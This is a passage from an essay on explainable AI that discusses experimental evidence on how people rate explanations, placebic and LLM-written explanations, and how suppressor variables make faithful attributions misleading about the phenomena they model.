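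*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) describes a historical example. In the 1690s, someone asked Isaac Newton which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. He calculated the right answer, but the verbal explanation he then gave would have produced wrong answers for slightly different versions of the problem. Shiffrin and colleagues argue that a model's accurate predictions strengthen the illusion of understanding the causes. Scientists are exposed to this illusion because they usually apply explanation methods to networks that predict well.

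The feeling of understanding has some value. De Regt, a philosopher of science, replied to Trout by arguing that understanding is relevant to knowledge. The psychological evidence is mixed. In *Getting a Grip on Insight* (2021), Laukkonen and colleagues found that "aha" experiences predicted correct solutions, but in *The Dark Side of Eureka* (2020) they found that artificially induced ones made facts feel true. Trout himself cites a study in which persistent, specially prepared feedback eliminated overconfidence.

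Experts who judge explanations without a ground truth get no feedback on whether they were right. A radiologist who learns the biopsy result for every scan she reads can find out when to trust her own confidence, but a climate scientist never learns which of the heatmaps she approved were correct, so she cannot calibrate her confidence in them. Experience with heatmaps whose correct answers are known could help if they are similar enough to the new ones.

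The better response may be to test understanding itself instead of the feeling of understanding. Ylikoski defines understanding as an ability that people show by correctly inferring what would happen if things were different. By that standard, someone could have exposed Newton's faulty explanation by changing the dice problem slightly. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, a reply to Shiffrin and colleagues, Heck (2026) recommends formal models and preregistration, which means recording a prediction before seeing the result. A scientist who wrote down where she expected the bright patches to be would at least find out whether she had known the answer beforehand.

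### What an expert's approval is worth

The premises establish that experts can be wrong but not how often, and an unreliable judge may still provide useful evidence. An invented example shows what determines how useful that evidence is. Suppose a network predicts a disease from gene activity, and each of 1,000 explanations names a few genes as important. An explanation is correct about the phenomenon if those genes really are associated with the disease. Half of the explanations are correct. Some look familiar because they name genes that experts already connect with the disease. These make up 70% of the correct explanations and 60% of the incorrect ones. Experts accept 90% of familiar explanations and 20% of unfamiliar ones.

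| Explanation | Total | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct and familiar | 350 | 315 | 35 |
| Correct but unfamiliar | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| Incorrect but familiar | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| Incorrect and unfamiliar | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| All | 1,000 | 655 | 345 |

The experts accept 655 explanations, of which 345 are correct, so their approval raises the chance that an explanation is correct from 50% to about 53%. They also reject 120 of the 150 correct but unfamiliar explanations (80%), which are the ones they could have learned from.

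Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

odds of correctness after acceptance = odds before × P(accept | correct) / P(accept | incorrect).

Here the experts accept 69% of correct explanations and 62% of incorrect ones, so their acceptance raises the odds that an explanation is correct by a factor of only 0.69/0.62, or about 1.11. To raise the chance of correctness from 50% to 95%, they would have to accept correct explanations 19 times as often as incorrect ones.

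The result depends on the invented numbers, so each row below changes one assumption and leaves the rest as they were.

| Changed assumption | Chance that an accepted explanation is correct |
|---|---:|
| None | 53% |
| Experts accept every familiar explanation and no unfamiliar ones | 54% |
| Five experts who find the same explanations familiar all accept | 54% |
| Five experts whose mistakes are unrelated all accept | 63% |
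| Experts also recognise and reject half of the incorrect explanations, using a known constraint | 69% |
| 90% of correct explanations look familiar, but only 20% of incorrect ones | 71% |
| 50% of correct explanations look familiar, and 60% of incorrect ones | 47% |

Making the experts more consistent hardly helps, because they are applying a poor test more strictly. Adding more experts with the same beliefs does not help much either, because they apply the same test. But if the experts' mistakes are unrelated, each new approval multiplies the odds by another 1.11, and enough approvals would amount to strong evidence.

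The constraint in the table could be that a gene which is never active in the sampled tissue cannot be associated with the disease there. If half of the incorrect explanations name such a gene, experts who check for this will reject those explanations without rejecting any correct ones. This raises the chance to 69%, but the experts still reject 80% of the correct but unfamiliar explanations.

Experts' judgements are also more informative when correct explanations are more likely to look familiar than incorrect ones, as they should be in a field that people already understand well. The last row shows the opposite case, in which correct explanations are *less* likely to look familiar. An expert's approval is then slight evidence against an explanation. This could happen if a network had found many new patterns while a faulty explanation method kept highlighting patterns that experts already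 knew.

Experts' judgement can also look better than it is. If 90% of the explanations had been correct to begin with, 91% of the accepted ones would have been correct, and the experts' judgement would have added only one percentage point.

Jin and colleagues prove a related result about decisions. Suppose a doctor accepts a network's diagnosis whenever its explanation convinces her and otherwise uses her own. If the explanations are just as convincing when the network is wrong, the two together cannot be more accurate than the better of them alone. In a simple case, the network is right 80% of the time, the doctor is right 70% of the time, and she accepts 90% of its diagnoses whether or not they are right. Their joint accuracy is then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70%, or 79%. For the pair to be more accurate than either alone, she has to accept right diagnoses sufficiently more often than wrong ones.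 The theorem is about whether diagnoses are correct and the invented example is about whether explanations are correct, but in both cases approval helps only if people approve correct ones more often than incorrect ones.

### Why the conclusion needs the word "alone"

A more general objection is that all science relies on judgement. Scientists judge which instrument to trust, which result is an error and when to stop checking. Keil (2010) argues in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that scientists may not differ much from laypeople in the gaps in their understanding, and that science succeeds partly because they learn to draw on what others understand. If fallible judgement could never support a conclusion, science would be impossible, including the science the networks contribute to.

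Haufe and colleagues' proposal also depends on judgement. They want researchers to define mathematically what counts as a correct explanation for each purpose, then test methods against that definition. But they acknowledge that nobody can readily prove that a definition captures what the people asking for an explanation wanted to know, and they recommend that teams from several disciplines seek consensus on it. If expert judgement were worthless, their proposal would therefore fail too.

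Haufe and colleagues take a narrower position. They call human judgement important but insufficient as the "(sole)" validation of an explanation. The replies to the premises support this position. Experts can provide real evidence when they apply a conservation law, reach the same view by unrelated routes, or have had feedback on similar cases. In each case, the evidence depends on something that someone can check separately from how convincing the experts find the explanation: whether the law holds, whether the routes were unrelated, or how often the experts were right before.

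Other fields already combine judgement with checks of this kind. Shiffrin and colleagues give the example of aircraft wing design, where the mathematical models work well but experts disagree about how deeply anyone understands them. Manufacturers test their designs in wind tunnels instead of relying solely on the equations or waiting for the experts to agree.

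## What experiments show about people's ratings of explanations

An expert's approval is evidence of quality only if she approves good explanations more often than bad ones. Experimenters can test this with a task that has known answers, such as a chess puzzle, by recording both how people rate an explanation and how well they perform with it. They usually measure performance by the accuracy of people's decisions, so these experiments mostly test whether people rate useful explanations higher. The experiments provide less evidence about faithfulness, because in many of them the researchers wrote the explanations themselves for an AI that did not exist.

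### Explanations that explain nothing

In the 1970s, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues approached 120 people at a library photocopier and asked to go first. When the researcher asked to copy only five pages, 60% of people agreed if they were given no reason and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the researcher said "because I have to make copies". Explanations like this, which sound like explanations but convey no information, are called *placebic*.

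Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested placebic explanations with a diet app. They asked 30 people with IT backgrounds to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones, such as a request for personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw fuller ones about calories and nutritional values.

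Participants then rated eight statements about trust and understanding from 1 to 5. The median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 without explanations, 4 with placebic ones and 5 with the fuller ones. On six of the eight statements, the placebic and fuller explanations had the same median. Four of the ten people in each explanation group chose the salad, and nobody in the group without explanations did. The groups were too small for Eiband and colleagues to test whether these differences were due to chance. The app was also a mock-up, so even the fuller explanations did not describe a real algorithm.

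*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) states that most explanations raise satisfaction whatever their quality, but its own results do not support this. The researchers had about 100 online workers practise chess puzzles with a computer that recommended moves, then solve more puzzles alone. A placebic explanation was "This move is the most advantageous." A useful one pointed out that the move attacked the king and rook at once. In a survey of 96 participants, satisfaction with the computer did not differ significantly between those given useful explanations, placebic ones or none (p = 0.85, meaning that chance alone would often produce differences this large). The researchers suspect that the explanations annoyed participants because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

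The explanations did affect performance. The test score, which rewarded solving a puzzle quickly and in few moves, averaged 0.129 after useful explanations, 0.102 after placebic ones and 0.110 after none. The difference between useful and placebic explanations was significant (p = 0.024), but the difference between useful ones and none was not. The result is fragile because the significance tests left out 163 of the 371 test attempts for being unfinished, slow or full of mistakes.

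Shymanski, Brue and Sen then ran a larger experiment, reported in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025). They asked 189 Americans, in three groups of 63, to choose the best ages for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Participants practised on ten cases before doing ten more without help. A placebic explanation said that claiming at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. A useful one said that the person would live a long time and should claim later to get higher monthly payments.

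In the test, people's choices were wrong by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after placebic ones and 2.87 after none. Errors were smaller after useful explanations than after placebic ones (p = 0.0025), although the type of explanation accounted for only about 6% of the variation in error. Satisfaction with the AI was nearly identical in these two groups, and a test for equivalence put the difference below half a point on a seven-point scale (p = 0.048). Placebic explanations again made people no more satisfied with their practice than no explanations did, so the two experiments do not show that people like any explanation better than none. They do suggest that people's satisfaction can fail to distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one.

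People who made smaller errors thought that the practice had prepared them better (r = −0.39) and that the explanations had helped them more (r = −0.32). But participants filled in the survey after the program had shown them their error on every answer, including during the test. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that the ratings reflected people's own performance more than the kind of explanation they had received.

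### Preferring the explanation that helps less

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared two kinds of explanation in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. They showed 102 people photographs of 24 meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. Eighteen people worked alone, 19 saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time, and 65 saw the recommendations with explanations. For half of the meals, the explanation was four photographs of meals that the AI had classed as similar, and for the other half it was a list of the main ingredients that the AI had recognised.

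People were right 46% of the time when working alone, 68% with recommendations and 74% with explanations as well. Those who saw explanations also rated the AI as more helpful (3.78 out of 5, against 3.26) and more trustworthy. Ratings and performance were therefore both higher with these explanations than without them, but the kind of explanation people rated higher was not the kind that led to better performance.

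| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---:|---:|
| People who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Most people preferred the list of ingredients, but they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with it. The photographs of meals the AI classed as similar could make a mistake easy to see. In one case, they made it obvious that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, so the list was worse only when the AI was wrong, which is when people most need an explanation that helps them notice.

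In a second experiment, 183 other people predicted the AI's decision instead of making their own. Researchers often use this as a *proxy task*, an easier substitute for the real one. The preference reversed, with 62% choosing the similar meals, and accuracy was 64% with either kind of explanation. A researcher who ran only this experiment would have been wrong about which explanation people prefer in real use and missed the difference in how well they caught mistakes.

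Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's output but can ignore it when making their own decision. When 11 volunteers thought aloud while making real decisions, eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention. A forecaster might also rate the same heatmap differently in a research meeting and on a busy morning. Prediction tasks can still provide evidence about faithfulness, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses them for this purpose, but they do not establish that an explanation will improve decisions.

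### Persuasion in both directions

Earlier studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice, but in nearly all of them the AI alone would have done even better. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct the other. The 1,626 participants, recruited online, judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short argument.

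On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of the answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. They tended to make people accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

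The book reviews were an exception, because when the AI was wrong about them, explanations of its answer raised people's accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most people could spot those mistakes themselves, and so learned to rely on the AI less. This fits the earlier argument that people judge explanations better when they know the subject well, although other differences between the tasks could also explain the result.

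In a study by Bansal and colleagues, more people called an AI's help useful when they saw explanations written by a person than when they saw only the AI's confidence, but their accuracy did not improve significantly on any of the tasks. The explanations included an argument for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. Among people judging beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for logic questions. The researchers had not planned the comparison of opinions in advance and did not test it for significance, so it is weaker evidence than the accuracy results.

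### What newer studies add

Later reviews have also found that explanations have small effects on performance. Haag's 2025 meta-analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, combined the results of many experiments and found that people did better with help from an AI that explained itself, but that the explanations were not the main reason. A later version also found that studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025) reviewed experiments with heatmaps and found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while the properties of the explanations had surprisingly little impact.

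Ratings correlate more strongly with each other than with performance. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites comparative research in which perceived explainability correlated strongly with trust but only modestly with accuracy. So if a paper reports that users found an explanation clear and also trusted the system, the second result may add little to the first.

The lack of a placebic group remains a problem. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), participants rated their trust in an optimisation system before and after it began giving explanations. Total trust scores rose whether the explanations were rules, pictures or sentences. With rules, the average rose from 56.4 to 59.9, or about 0.4 standard deviations. Because the comparison was with no explanation, the rise could have come from the explanations' content or from their mere presence.

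*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested *counterfactual explanations*, which describe how an input would have to change for the model's output to change. Participants saw a counterfactual with a single value, an "interval" version with a range of values, feature importance scores, or no explanation, and had to estimate both the true answer and the AI's prediction. Only the interval version significantly improved both their understanding of the model and the trust they showed in their behaviour. Feature importance scores, the closest of these to a heatmap, did not. Explanations can therefore increase trust and understanding together, but researchers had to measure what people did to find out which ones would.

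### Fluent explanations from language models

Explanations written by a language model may be especially hard to judge by how they sound, because the model can write a fluent justification for almost anything. A heatmap can at least look strange when something has gone wrong.

*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) had 80 people guess whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last. Participants then saw predictions from a simulated AI that was right half the time, and could change their answers. Half of the participants also saw explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of each song's lyrics. The predictions were not based on that line, so the explanations had no faithfulness. Of the 23 people who commented on the explanations' plausibility, only two called them implausible. Nobody pointed out that some explanations mentioned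 the singer's delivery, although the AI had supposedly received only the lyrics, title, artist and country.

People who saw these explanations reported slightly more trust, with a median of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 for people who saw none. But they acted on the AI's advice slightly less. Seven of them changed at least one answer, compared with ten of those who saw no explanations. Both differences are uncertain, because Spillner and colleagues found no significant differences in behaviour and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire.

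The link between reported and demonstrated trust is clearer in *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with an AI. Participants who said they trusted the AI more also followed its recommendations more often (r = 0.425), but reported trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so, and about 7% of the variation in how often they used the explanations. Fluent explanations did not persuade everyone, since some participants read them critically and took visible logical fallacies as a sign that the AI's decision was unreliable.

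*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested language models' explanations on a larger scale, but without human participants. Two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned feature attributions for forecasts of a household's electricity use into prose. Explanations of this kind had scored at least 4 out of 5 for quality in an earlier study. The same two models then acted as readers in five experiments, making 2,730 judgements, such as estimates of how wrong a forecast was.

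Lukassen and colleagues ran five experiments on two language models, and the explanations did not improve accuracy in any of them. In the first, the models estimated the size of the error correctly 41.7% of the time with the attributions and the forecaster's track record, and 39.2% when they also had the explanation. The uncertainty was large enough that the explanation could have helped or harmed accuracy considerably. Lukassen and colleagues also report that the explanations inflated confidence, and that placebic text did much the same. In the first experiment, however, average confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.81 out of 5 with the attributions and track record alone, and the further rise to 3.92 with the explanation was not significant. The results are reason to suspect that people would respond similarly, but the experiments tested only language models.

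### When two human yardsticks disagree

Researchers can score explanations against human annotations, such as the words highlighted in HateXplain, instead of asking people to rate each explanation. If both methods measured the same human sense of quality, they would rank explanations in much the same order.

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, checked this with systems that answer questions from Wikipedia and select the sentences that support each answer. One question asks for the area of the desert that surrounds the town of Ghanzi. Human annotators marked two sentences, one placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari and one giving the desert's area. A system gave the right answer but selected only the first of these, along with an irrelevant sentence about Ghanzi. The usual score, called F1, combines precision P (the share of selected sentences that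 are right) with recall R (the share of right sentences that the system selected):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Here P and R are both 0.5, so F1 is also 0.5. But the system missed the only sentence that contained the answer, so this explanation would do little to help a reader check the answer.

Schuff and colleagues had 75 online workers judge 15 sets of answers and explanations, with five workers per set. Ten sets came from real systems, and the researchers constructed the other five. Among other things, the workers rated whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct and whether it helped them understand how the system had reached it. Most correlations between automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5. In two earlier studies that Schuff and colleagues describe, the best of ten or more automatic scores reached average correlations of only 0.29 and 0.39 with human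 ratings. In the second study, two different human ratings correlated with each other at 0.82.

A public leaderboard ranked the systems by a version of F1 that covered both answers and explanations. This score correlated moderately with people's ratings among earlier systems, but the correlation fell among later ones and sometimes became negative. Schuff and colleagues think this happened because developers were building systems to score well. The trend is uncertain, though, because there were only ten real systems.

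Human ratings and the automatic score both measure plausibility, so a disagreement between them does not show that the automatic score is wrong. Schuff and colleagues assume that the explanations are faithful. A researcher who reports that an explanation "agrees with human judgement" still has to specify which judgement.

### From known answers to unknown ones

Most participants in these experiments were laypeople recruited online, and none of the experiments asked scientists to judge explanations of models in their own field. Shymanski and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to experts, and cite evidence that ratings are more informative when the raters know the task. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) studies trust and diagnostic performance in breast cancer care. Results from medicine may not carry over to fields that lack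 a test, such as a biopsy, to establish the correct answer.

A more basic limit is that experimenters can measure people's accuracy only on tasks with clear right answers. Bansal and colleagues deliberately left out ambiguous reviews for this reason. Similarly, experimenters can show that people were too satisfied with an explanation only if they have an independent measure of how good it was. Experiments can therefore measure the error in ratings only where quality can be measured another way, which is where ratings are least needed.

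*Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) comes closest to testing the case where no ground truth exists. In this online experiment, 162 people used an unreliable system on a task whose answers they could hardly assess. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations rated their trust significantly higher than those who saw only the system's predictions. The experimenters knew that the system was unreliable, but in research on an unexplained phenomenon, nobody would know whether it was.

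None of these experiments shows how often a climate scientist would approve a wrong heatmap, so that rate has to be inferred. Scientists' knowledge may make it lower than among online workers, but their lack of feedback may make it higher.

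## Explanations that are true of the model and misleading about the world

A scientist can misunderstand a phenomenon even when her explanation of the model is entirely accurate. Haufe and colleagues show this with a model that has only two inputs. The target is Y, the second input X₂ is noise unrelated to Y, and the first input is

X₁ = Y − X₂.

X₁ is Y − X₂, where X₂ is noise, so the best model adds the two inputs and always recovers Y. For example, if Y is 1 and the noise is 5, then X₁ is −4, and −4 + 5 = 1. The model gives each input a weight of 1, so an explanation that calls them equally important describes the model faithfully. But someone who had only X₂ could do no better than guess Y.

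### Inputs that only cancel noise

X₂ is a *suppressor variable*, an input that carries no information about the target on its own but helps a model cancel noise in another input. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out that a suppressor is independent of the target overall but depends on it given the other input. Among cases with the same X₁, knowing X₂ is enough to work out Y.

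*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from brain recordings. One channel picks up a brain signal mixed with a strong heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal, so the best model gives the channels weights of 1 and −1. A researcher who assumed that large weights mark the channels containing the brain signal would wrongly conclude that both contain it.

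A medical example from Haufe and colleagues' 2026 paper concerns a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so the model has to correct each reading for the patient's age. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a normal reading is 100 plus half the person's age, and that the risk of disease depends only on how far a reading is above normal. A reading of 135 is 20 above normal for a 30-year-old but exactly normal for a 70-year-old. The model therefore calculates

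excess = reading − 100 − 0.5 × age.

If people of all ages are equally likely to have a given excess, they are also equally likely to have the disease, so age alone does not predict it. Yet a faithful explanation will show that being older lowers the predicted risk. This is true among people with the same reading, but a doctor could easily take it to mean that old age protects against the disease.

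### Working out the weights

Real inputs rarely share their noise so exactly. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a less tidy case in which Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the inputs are

X₁ = Y + H₁ and X₂ = H₂.

H₁ and H₂ are normally distributed noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. Only X₁ contains anything about Y, but X₂ helps the model estimate the noise in X₁. The best estimate of H₁ is (c·s₁/s₂)X₂, so the model subtracts it:

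X₁ − (c·s₁/s₂)X₂.

Multiplying both weights by the same positive number would not change which class the model chooses. Wilming and colleagues therefore scale them so that their squares add up to 1, which gives

w₁ = α and w₂ = −α·c·s₁/s₂, where α = (1 + (c·s₁/s₂)²)^(−1/2).

In one of their illustrations, the noise has variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. Then s₁/s₂ = √(0.8/0.5) ≈ 1.265 and c·s₁/s₂ ≈ 1.012, so α ≈ 1/√(1 + 1.012²) ≈ 0.703. The weights are therefore about 0.70 on the informative input and −0.71 on the suppressor.

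That large second weight reduces the variance of the noise from 0.8 to 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²), or about 0.29, and raises accuracy from 87% with X₁ alone to 97%. With X₂ alone, accuracy would be 50%.

In an example from the 2013 paper, the best model even gives the suppressor, which is uninformative, twice the weight of the informative channel. But raw weights depend partly on the units of measurement. In the example with weights of 0.70 and −0.71, multiplying the absolute value of each weight by the standard deviation of its input gives about 0.94 for X₁ and 0.50 for the suppressor. The informative input then scores higher, although the suppressor's score is still far from zero.

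### A property that popular methods lack

Haufe and colleagues argue that people who see an input highlighted usually assume that it has something to do with the target. A method that justifies this assumption has the *statistical association property*. It gives an input a (statistically significant) non-zero score only if the input is associated with the target:

eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ Xⱼ is not independent of Y.

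Here eⱼ is the score of input Xⱼ. The property is a minimum requirement, since even a method that scores every input zero satisfies it. Many popular methods do not satisfy it, as Wilming and colleagues' example shows.

| Method | How it works | Result for the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how the output responds to a small change in an input | −0.71, the model's weight |
| LIME | Fits a simple linear model to the outputs near one case | A score proportional to that weight |
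| Layerwise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition | Pass the output score back through the network | Scores that, in their usual forms, reflect that weight |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients between a baseline and the actual input | Non-zero unless the input equals the baseline |
| SHAP | Shares the output among the inputs by averaging what each adds to different combinations of the others | Usually non-zero, whether or not it allows for correlations between inputs |
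| Partial dependence plot | Plots the average output for each value of an input | A line with a slope of −0.71 |
| Permutation importance | Shuffles an input's values and measures the increase in squared error | 0.51, against 1.91 for X₁ |
| Counterfactual explanation | Finds the smallest change that would alter the decision | Changes X₂ about as much as X₁ |

SHAP is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Some versions give the suppressor, X₂, a value of zero, depending on how they measure what an input adds. Common removal tests will not reveal the problem, because deleting X₂ makes the model less accurate.

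The *Pattern* method, which the 2013 paper introduced, avoids the problem by measuring the covariance between each input and the model's output. For the suppressor, this is

0.703·c·s₁·s₂ − 0.711·s₂² = 0.356 − 0.356 = 0.

The two terms cancel because the model has removed all the noise that X₂ could help it remove. Wilming and colleagues found that other methods that use correlations in the training data also gave the suppressor zero. Brain researchers already use the correction. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it to a classifier's weights instead of interpreting them directly. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extended the idea to individual predictions of non-linear models, and the explanations highlighted fewer uninformative inputs.

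However, the statistical association property can be too strict. A method that has it would have to give both coins in the earlier example a score of zero, because you can tell whether the coins landed differently only by looking at both results together. This seriously limits the method's use for discovery, such as finding unknown combinations of genes that jointly affect a disease, which is one of the uses Haufe and colleagues discuss. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their example contains no such interactions, and that researchers still need a clear definition of importance for cases that have them.

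### Two mistakes an expert could make

In the blood pressure example, an expert who knows that age is unrelated to the disease may think the model has learned something false. She may then discard a model that makes the best possible predictions, or dismiss an accurate explanation as faulty. An expert who does not know whether age is related to the disease may conclude that it is, and start looking for a biological reason.

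Studying the scores more closely would not help either expert. A model could also give X₁ and X₂ equal weights if they were independent and each carried some information about the target, and the explanation would look the same. To tell the two situations apart, the experts need to know how the inputs relate to each other and to the target.

Mistakes like these can cause harm. In the 2013 paper's hypothetical example, a surgeon who relies on a classifier's weights to decide where to cut may remove the wrong brain tissue and miss the right tissue. Acting on a counterfactual explanation can also be pointless. In the blood pressure example, a patient who overstated her age by ten years would lower her predicted risk without becoming any healthier.

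It is unclear how often this happens. Haufe and colleagues think suppressors are widespread, and suggest that lighting and weather could be suppressors in photographs. But *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* says their practical effect is hard to estimate and likely to vary between fields. Wilming and colleagues also acknowledge that an input exactly independent of the target is an idealisation.

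Some evidence suggests that the danger is limited when the signal is strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, took recordings from electrodes in one patient's brain and added an artificial signal to some of the 38 usable channels. They varied the signal's strength and the number of channels that contained it, then trained two kinds of linear model to detect it. Channels without the signal ranked misleadingly high only when the signal was weak, and even then they rarely reached the top ten. But Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda add that researchers cannot easily tell whether their own data resemble the safe cases. A scientist studying an unexplained phenomenon may not know how strong its signal is.

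### Why perfecting the model and the explanation is not enough

The model that adds X₁ and X₂ predicts Y without error, and its two weights are a complete and faithful explanation of it. But neither input causes Y. X₁ is an effect of Y and X₂ is unrelated to it, so changing either one would not change Y.

Oh and Jin argue that this problem is general. Researchers check a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither check uses the structure of the phenomenon, meaning its causes, its mechanisms and what would happen if things were different. They conclude that no improvement on these checks can justify a claim about that structure, and support this with three cases, each with a better model than the one before.

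DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The heatmaps highlighted parts of the body, but also the edges of the images and the markers that show left and right. Swapping the markers between positive and negative images changed the networks' output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, which confirmed that the markers mattered. The positive and negative images came from different sources, and the markers helped the networks tell those sources apart. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The heatmaps accurately showed what the networks used, but researchers needed to know where the images came from to recognise that the markers had nothing to do with the disease.

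The problem is harder when a misleading clue works everywhere. Suppose that at every hospital researchers can test, sick patients always lie differently from healthy ones for their X-rays. A network that detects posture and one that detects disease will then make identical predictions, so no accuracy test on those patients can distinguish them. A sick patient who lay like a healthy one would reveal the difference, but collecting more ordinary records from these hospitals would not include one. Researchers would have to alter an image or find a hospital that positions everyone the same way.

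In the third case, a model matches the phenomenon on every input and relies on no misleading clue, but its internal steps may still differ from those of the phenomenon. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* gives a simple parallel with two programs that calculate factorials, such as 7! = 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. One stores a running product, while the other builds a chain of unfinished multiplications and completes them at the end. Both always give the same answer, so no one can tell from the answer which procedure produced it.

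Oh and Jin conclude that a scientist whose perfect model happens to share the phenomenon's structure is merely lucky. They argue that her evidence cannot justify her belief because she would have the same evidence if the model worked differently. Applied strictly, this standard would rule out much ordinary evidence. A reading from a good thermometer can justify a belief about the temperature, even though a broken thermometer might show the same number. Whether evidence justifies a belief depends on how often such evidence leads to true beliefs. But Oh and Jin also argue that machine learning models ordinarily work differently from the phenomena they predict, and a scientist cannot estimate how often the two match from predictions and faithful explanations alone. Their conclusion therefore holds without the stricter standard.

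Researchers could try to solve the problem by building causal knowledge into the model, so that it can only represent mechanisms of the right kind. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation could then describe the phenomenon correctly. But the researchers would have supplied that part of the structure themselves, so finding it in the explanation would not be a discovery. The constraints would also leave open how the model carries out each permitted step.

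### How something could happen and how it does

An explanation of a model can still suggest what to investigate. Philosophers distinguish a *how-possibly explanation*, which describes something that could produce a phenomenon, from a *how-actually explanation*, which describes what actually produces it. Sullivan illustrates the difference with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a board to represent people of different races. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved it to the nearest empty space, and he repeated this until there were no more coins to move. The board ended up segregated, even though a coin could stay in place with only 30% of its neighbours of its own kind.

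Schelling's model showed that mild preferences could produce segregation without any institutional racism, but not that they had done so in any real city. Researchers tested this years later and found limited evidence that such preferences are a real cause. Until then, the model had high *link uncertainty*, Sullivan's term for a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon. Studying the model itself more closely could not have reduced that uncertainty.

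Sullivan argues that the same is true of neural networks, and compares three whose inner workings are about equally hard to understand. One identifies skin cancer from photographs, and doctors already have good reason to connect a mole's appearance with cancer. Another, called *deep patient*, predicts diseases from medical records. It did unexpectedly badly on diabetes without complications, which its developers thought might be because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, which can be clues to a disease but don't cause it. The third guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. It was strikingly accurate, but it relied partly on grooming and photographic conventions, which are not evidence about the biological origins of sexual orientation that its developers hoped to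 study.

All three networks can offer how-possibly explanations, but the evidence for connecting them to causes in the world differs greatly. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, adds that a model can teach people about a phenomenon without resembling it. A photograph with inverted colours supports the same conclusions as the original if the viewer knows how to convert the colours back, but researchers may not know the right conversion for a neural network. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, challenges Sullivan's comparison with simple models such as Schelling's and treats machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe patterns but not the mechanism behind them.

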